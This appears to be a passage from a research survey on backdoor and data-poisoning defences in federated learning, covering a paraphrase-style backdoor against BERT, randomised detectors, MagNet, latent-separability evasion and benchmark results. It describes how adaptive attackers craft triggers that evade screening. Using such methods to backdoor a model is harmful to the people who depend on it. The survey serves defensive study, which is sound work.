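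Kim and colleagues also tested an attack without fixed trigger words on BERT, which had to judge whether film reviews were positive. In this attack, another language model paraphrases the training sentences, and BERT learns to react to that model's style. The filters kept the attack's success rate below 50%, which is what they expect from guessing between two labels. When the only defence was adding noise or limiting the size of updates, the success rate averaged 61%.

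The call for lighter methods comes from the time filtering takes. For a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, combining the updates took 3.9 seconds with a simple limit or noise, 27 seconds with filtering and 63 seconds with FLAME. Checking each client's own sentences would avoid comparing updates with one another but add work on the clients.

Kim and colleagues do not propose a text counterpart to blurring or saliency maps. A client could delete a rare word that acts as a trigger, but a trigger made by paraphrasing has no single word to delete. Among the methods described earlier, only ProtegoFed screens training text directly. It groups examples statistically, so it does not need a list of known triggers.

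### A test that would measure generalisation

The available results are hard to compare because they combine different triggers with different false-alarm rates. Zeng and colleagues' average of 98.5%, for example, includes results with about 1% false alarms and others with 12%. A better test would leave out one kind of trigger at a time:

1. Collect patches, blended pictures, pieces of distributed triggers, sample-specific patterns and semantic triggers. Vary position, size and strength at random within each kind.
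2. Train the detector on all kinds except one.
3. Set the threshold so that it flags 1% of clean images from clients whose data played no part in the training.
4. Measure the share of triggered images it finds for the kind left out, and separately for new triggers of the kinds it knows.
5. Repeat this until each kind has been left out once.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) offers a partial precedent for testing input screening. It trained 288 models to test a detector of backdoored models, choosing the triggers' pattern, size, position and poisoning rate at random, and kept only the backdoors that worked. A test of input screening should also leave out triggers that have no effect, since missing them does no harm.

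The clean images should be chosen as carefully as the triggers. They should include photos of people wearing real sunglasses and photos with the date printed by the camera, because a detector is likely to confuse these with triggered images. With 10,000 clean images, the test could measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. The results should also include the rate for each client, since an average of 1% could mean that one client in a hundred loses all its data.

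The same test works for statistical checks, without the training step and at the same false-alarm rate. For these checks, the test should also vary the share of triggered images on each client, because a check that finds 150 triggered images in a class may miss five. The test should also include training a model on the images each check lets through and measuring the attack success rate. In the tests with smooth triggers, a detector that caught about four fifths of the triggered images seems to have left the backdoor almost intact.

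## Whether screening holds against an attacker who knows how it works

An attacker who knows how a screening method works can search for triggers it misses. Zeng and colleagues did this on a small scale when they searched for smooth patterns to test their own frequency detector. Hou and colleagues try to make such searches harder by sending their filters to clients at random. An attacker who slips images into an honest client's data then doesn't know which filter will check them, so they can't tune the trigger to it.

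### What random assignment adds

Suppose a share $q$ of the library's detectors misses a certain trigger, and $n$ contaminated clients each hold one detector, drawn independently. Then

$$P(\text{all clients catch it}) = (1-q)^n, \qquad \text{expected number that miss it} = nq$$

If the trigger has an independent 30% chance of evading each client's detector, the probability that all ten contaminated clients catch it is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. On average, three of them train on it.

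| Share of detectors that miss the trigger | All ten clients catch it | Clients that train on it, on average | Chance that at least three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 10% | 35% | 1 | 7% |
| 30% | 3% | 3 | 62% |

Random assignment therefore reduces the amount of poison but rarely keeps all of it out, unless the detectors are already very good. A client could do better by drawing a new detector in every round and permanently setting aside every image it flags. A triggered image would then have a $0.3^5$, or 0.24%, chance of getting through five rounds. But false alarms would also accumulate, and the poison could still do some damage in the first rounds.

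The attacker can also choose the trigger. Suppose a library has ten detectors, each of which misses 30% of the triggers an attacker might try. If their misses are independent, only about one trigger in 170,000 evades all ten. If they all miss the same triggers, 30% of triggers evade all ten, and an attacker who tests a few candidates on copies of the detectors will soon find one. Assigning detectors at random then makes no difference, because every client's detector misses that trigger. The protection therefore depends on how much the detectors differ, and detectors trained on the same triggers and the same clean images probably share many weaknesses. For example, every detector in a library of frequency detectors would have trouble with smooth triggers.

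An attacker who controls some clients can easily get copies of the detectors. If ten malicious clients each receive one of 20 detectors at random every round, the attacker has about 8 different detectors after the first round and about 18 after the fifth. Trusted hardware could hide a detector's weights from the device's owner, but the owner might still learn which images the detector flags. Neither the abstract by Hou and colleagues nor the surveys that describe their filters report how often a trigger that evades one filter also evades another.

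### The precedent of MagNet

Random selection has a longer history in defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a trained model misclassify them. These attacks don't poison the training data, but the defender's problem is similar. In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) proposed drawing detectors at random from a large collection, for each session or even each image, and compared this random choice to a secret key in cryptography.

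MagNet's detectors are autoencoders, networks that learn to copy their input. Since they train only on normal images, they should copy unusual ones badly, and MagNet rejects an image if the copying error exceeds a threshold. Another autoencoder redraws the images that pass, to remove small alterations. To make the networks differ, Meng and Chen trained $n$ of them together with the loss

$$L(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{MSE}\big(x,\,ae_i(x)\big)-\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{MSE}\Big(ae_i(x),\,\tfrac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}ae_j(x)\Big)$$

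where $ae_i(x)$ is the copy that network $i$ makes of image $x$, and MSE is the mean squared error. The first sum rewards accurate copies, and the second rewards copies that differ from the average. A larger α gives more varied networks that copy less accurately.

Meng and Chen reported that random selection raised accuracy against the strongest attack they tested from 0%, when the attacker knew the exact networks, to 80%, when the attacker knew everything except the networks' weights. They said this depends on the condition that images that fool one autoencoder rarely fool another, which they supported with experiments but no theoretical analysis.

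Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, showed that an attacker can succeed without knowing which network the defender has picked. They trained 32 autoencoders, separate from the defender's 16, and made images that fooled their own set. These images also fooled the defender's networks in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, because networks trained for the same task made similar mistakes. Carlini and Wagner trained the defender's networks themselves, and for CIFAR-10 they had to rebuild the defence from its description.

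Strengthening the detectors didn't fully solve the problem either. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) tested versions of MagNet with larger networks or additional detectors. One attack still got about 70% of its images past one version and about 50% past another.

MagNet is an imperfect guide to federated screening. An adversarial example has to fool a model only once, whereas a trigger has to evade detection on many images and still teach the model to respond to it later. But a poisoner can succeed even if screening removes most of the images. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who relies on secret weights test the defence with attacks developed on a separately trained copy. The server could do the same by training a second library, finding triggers that evade it, and counting how many also evade the first.

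### When poisoned and clean images share the same features

Because a statistical check has no secret weights, an attacker can run the same algorithm on the poisoned data beforehand and change the data until the check no longer flags it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* warns that an attacker who knows the type of defence can break the assumption behind it. Its main example is the assumption that poisoned and clean samples can be separated.

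Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) examined this assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, a retitled version of *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*. They confirmed that the two groups separate under many existing attacks and suggested two reasons. A network may learn such a strong response to the trigger that it overrides everything else in the image. It may also learn the trigger as a shortcut, almost as a second task that has little to do with the first.

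Qi and colleagues designed poisoned data that makes the network weigh the trigger together with the rest of the image, so that the features of poisoned and clean images mix. They report that defences that rely on separating those features then failed, while the backdoor still worked well and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Unlike in most earlier attacks of this kind, the attacker in their tests supplies data but has no other influence on training, so honest clients with contaminated data are exposed too.

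SCRUB-FL depends on this assumption, since both of its detectors look for a separate group in a network's features. If the features of clean and poisoned images mix, clients would flag more or less arbitrary images and train their generators on them, and the server would then unlearn the wrong content. FL-PBM is less directly affected because it clusters pixels. But it assumes that suspicious images form one group compact enough for a silhouette score of 0.9, and poisoned images that differ greatly from one another may not. Both conclusions are inferences, because neither Qi's team nor Wehbi's tested these methods against such data. In federated training, updates from other clients also change the features, which could help either the attacker or the defender.

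A trained trigger detector classifies each image separately, so mixed features don't affect it. This is a reason to use both kinds of check, although an attacker could try to evade both at once.

### What independent tests of federated defences found

Independent tests have mostly covered defences that act on updates or models. In an early example, *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) tested seven defences on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with 20 clients, usually 4 of them malicious. Their own attack changes a small share of the model's least important weights and adapts the trigger to the model.

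The attack got past all three defences that refine the finished model. Bulyan, which combines only values that most updates agree on, resisted it for longer. After 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 10% with 2 malicious clients, 61% with 4 and 81% with 6. Bulyan reduced accuracy from 71.7% to 61.0% even when there was no attack. CRFL, which limits the size of the weights and adds noise, could stop the attack in most rounds, but only with so much noise that the model lost nearly half its accuracy. Fang and Chen concluded that no defence was a cure-all and recommended Bulyan or CRFL only where some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

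The BackFed benchmark of Dao and colleagues covers more attacks, all under the same conditions. In its CIFAR-10 tests, the server picked 10 of 100 clients at random in each round. Of all clients, 10% were malicious, and they poisoned 20 of the 64 images in every training batch. The attacks lasted 300 rounds, and the table gives the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds, in per cent.

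| Trigger | No defence | FLAME | BackdoorIndicator | MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 58.2 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 12.2 |
| Distributed patch | 37.8 | 49.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Rare, atypical images | 46.6 | 58.0 | 24.4 | 35.4 |
| A3FL (optimised trigger) | 96.9 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 60.5 |
| IBA (optimised trigger) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Every attack worked at least as well with FLAME as with no defence. In the fixed-patch test, FLAME flagged only 12% of the malicious updates, and 96% of the updates it flagged came from honest clients, so it mainly removed updates that would have diluted the malicious ones. MultiKrum did best against the fixed patch, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates, which a real server would not have.

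BackdoorIndicator limited A3FL to 17.2% in Dao and colleagues' own tests, although they state that optimised triggers defeat all the detectors. IBA defeated all six detectors they tested. Its trigger worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the attacker had poisoned anything, because it exploits features that the model learns from clean data. Even a perfect check of the training images would not prevent that part of the attack.

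Dao and colleagues also found errors that made some attacks look stronger than they are. The published code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and correcting this made the attack much weaker. The Neurotoxin evaluation used the same data for poisoning and testing. The study that introduced distributed triggers assumed that all malicious clients take part in the same rounds. When the BackFed benchmark selected clients at random, the distributed trigger did worse than a fixed patch of the same size. Dao and colleagues also criticise defences that assume the server has clean data, as SCRUB-FL does.

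### How researchers test backdoor defences

Problems with testing extend well beyond federated learning. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025, almost all from nine leading machine learning or security conferences. Fewer than 5% of the defences act only before training, the category that includes most input screening.

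About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at machine-learning conferences). These figures don't match the introduction's claim that researchers "almost never" test against such attackers. But a paper can consider an adaptive attacker without testing a strong one, and Abad and colleagues warn that including one does not prove that a defence works. They also found that 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, about 5% of the papers report running time, and only nine measure how well the attacks hide.

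Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments comparing 15 defences in centralised training. One of these was spectral signatures, which SCRUB-FL also uses. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average attack success rate with this defence was 41% when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned and 95% when 20% was. According to the theory, heavier poisoning should be easier to find. The defence may have done worse against it because the method deletes a preset share of the images, and they used the default settings for every defence.

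Metasift, one of the two tested defences that work on data before training, had results that varied widely between datasets. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, it was the only defence that succeeded, with an attack success rate below 1% and about 71% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was about 13% even without an attack. A screening method that works on one image dataset may therefore be useless on another, and most federated screening methods have been tested on only one or two.

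A low attack success rate in a single run could also be due to chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times with each defence on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them.

Their guidelines for a fair test include the following:

- Use several model families, datasets of different difficulty, and attacks that hide in different ways.
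- Always include an adaptive attacker.
- Give every defence in a comparison the same amount of tuning.
- Repeat the experiments and report the spread as well as the average.
- Report running time, and the effect of the defence when there is no attack.

The tests of FL-PBM and SCRUB-FL fall short of these guidelines on adaptive attackers and running time, but they go beyond the usual MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets by using traffic signs.

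### Layered defences against a fully informed attacker

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested defences against a worst-case attacker that knows the defence and its settings and sees every honest update before sending any of its own. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, this attacker broke seven defences using one to four malicious clients. It needed one for Krum, two for FLAME, and four for Multi-Metrics, which compares updates by several measures of distance. Fenaux and colleagues say they broke 13 defences, but they only designed the attacks on the other six and did not run them.

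They explain the failures by how far a malicious update lies from the honest ones, a distance they call $\delta$. Defences that look for outliers stop an attack if $\delta$ is above some value $\delta_1$. Defences that clean the model afterwards stop it if $\delta$ is below some value $\delta_2$, because a weak backdoor is easy to remove. An attacker who faces both kinds can succeed only if

$$\delta_2 < \delta < \delta_1$$

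There is no such gap if cleaning can remove everything that gets past the outlier check. To test whether it can, Fenaux and colleagues combined existing defences with further training on 2,000 clean images held by the server. The table shows results, in per cent, for the three combinations that withstood attacks by 8 malicious clients out of 20. The first column covers four attacks from earlier studies.

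| Outlier check, followed by further training | ASR, existing attacks | ASR, adaptive attacker | Clean accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 3.2–3.9 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 3.6–21.7 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 3.1–3.8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |

Without the further training, the adaptive attacker succeeded at least 98% of the time against each of these defences, so the second layer made a large difference. However, Fenaux and colleagues seem to count a defence as broken only if the attack success rate exceeds 50%. The combination with Multi-Metrics is "undefeated" by that standard, although the backdoor still works on more than a third of triggered images. Existing attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against the same combination, so tests without an adaptive attacker can be very misleading. Three other combinations failed, two of them with only two malicious clients,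 so adding a second layer is not enough by itself.

The same reasoning may apply to input screening, although Fenaux and colleagues did not test it. A detector finds strong triggers more easily than faint ones, but a faint trigger may leave a backdoor that is easier to remove from the model. If the detector can find even the faintest trigger whose backdoor survives cleaning, the attacker cannot get past both defences. But the face experiments showed that a trigger that is hard to see, such as faint sunglasses, can still leave a strong backdoor, so some triggers may get past both.

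### What hiding a trigger costs the attacker

Supporters of screening can reply that evasion has a price even when it succeeds. The experiments measure this price in different ways:

- To beat MagNet, Carlini and Wagner had to change images more than they did without a defence. The average size of the change rose by 37% on MNIST and by 50% on CIFAR-10, which they describe as a slight increase.
- Qi and colleagues found that the steps that hide poisoned samples among clean ones can greatly reduce the attack success rate. They recovered most of the loss by other changes to the trigger.
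- On Tiny-ImageNet, Fang and Chen's attack succeeded 71% of the time with a fixed trigger and 99% with one adapted to the model. A detector that forced an attacker to give up the best trigger could therefore make a noticeable difference.

Zeng and colleagues' smooth pattern evaded the original frequency detector and still worked almost every time, which suggests that evading a detector need not weaken a backdoor much. None of these experiments gradually increased the pressure from a detector and measured how much the backdoor weakened, so the trade-off between evasion and backdoor strength remains unknown for federated screening.

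Combining checks should make an attack harder. If a detector misses 30% of triggered images, a statistical check misses 40%, and their errors are independent, 12% will get past both. An attacker who knows how both checks work will look for images that both miss, so the true share could be much higher. Even 12% may be enough if the attacker submits many images. Of 500 triggered images, 60 would remain, about as many as Chen and colleagues needed in their much larger face dataset.

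Random assignment could be more useful as an alarm. With ten contaminated clients and a trigger that evades 30% of the detectors, at least one client almost certainly has a detector that catches it. Each client could tell the server how many images its detector flagged, without sending the images, and the server could then send the detector with an unusually high count to everyone. A client with 570 clean images and 30 triggered ones would report about 36 alarms instead of the usual 6 if its detector caught the trigger. However, malicious clients could send false counts, and a trigger that every detector in the library misses would raise no alarm.
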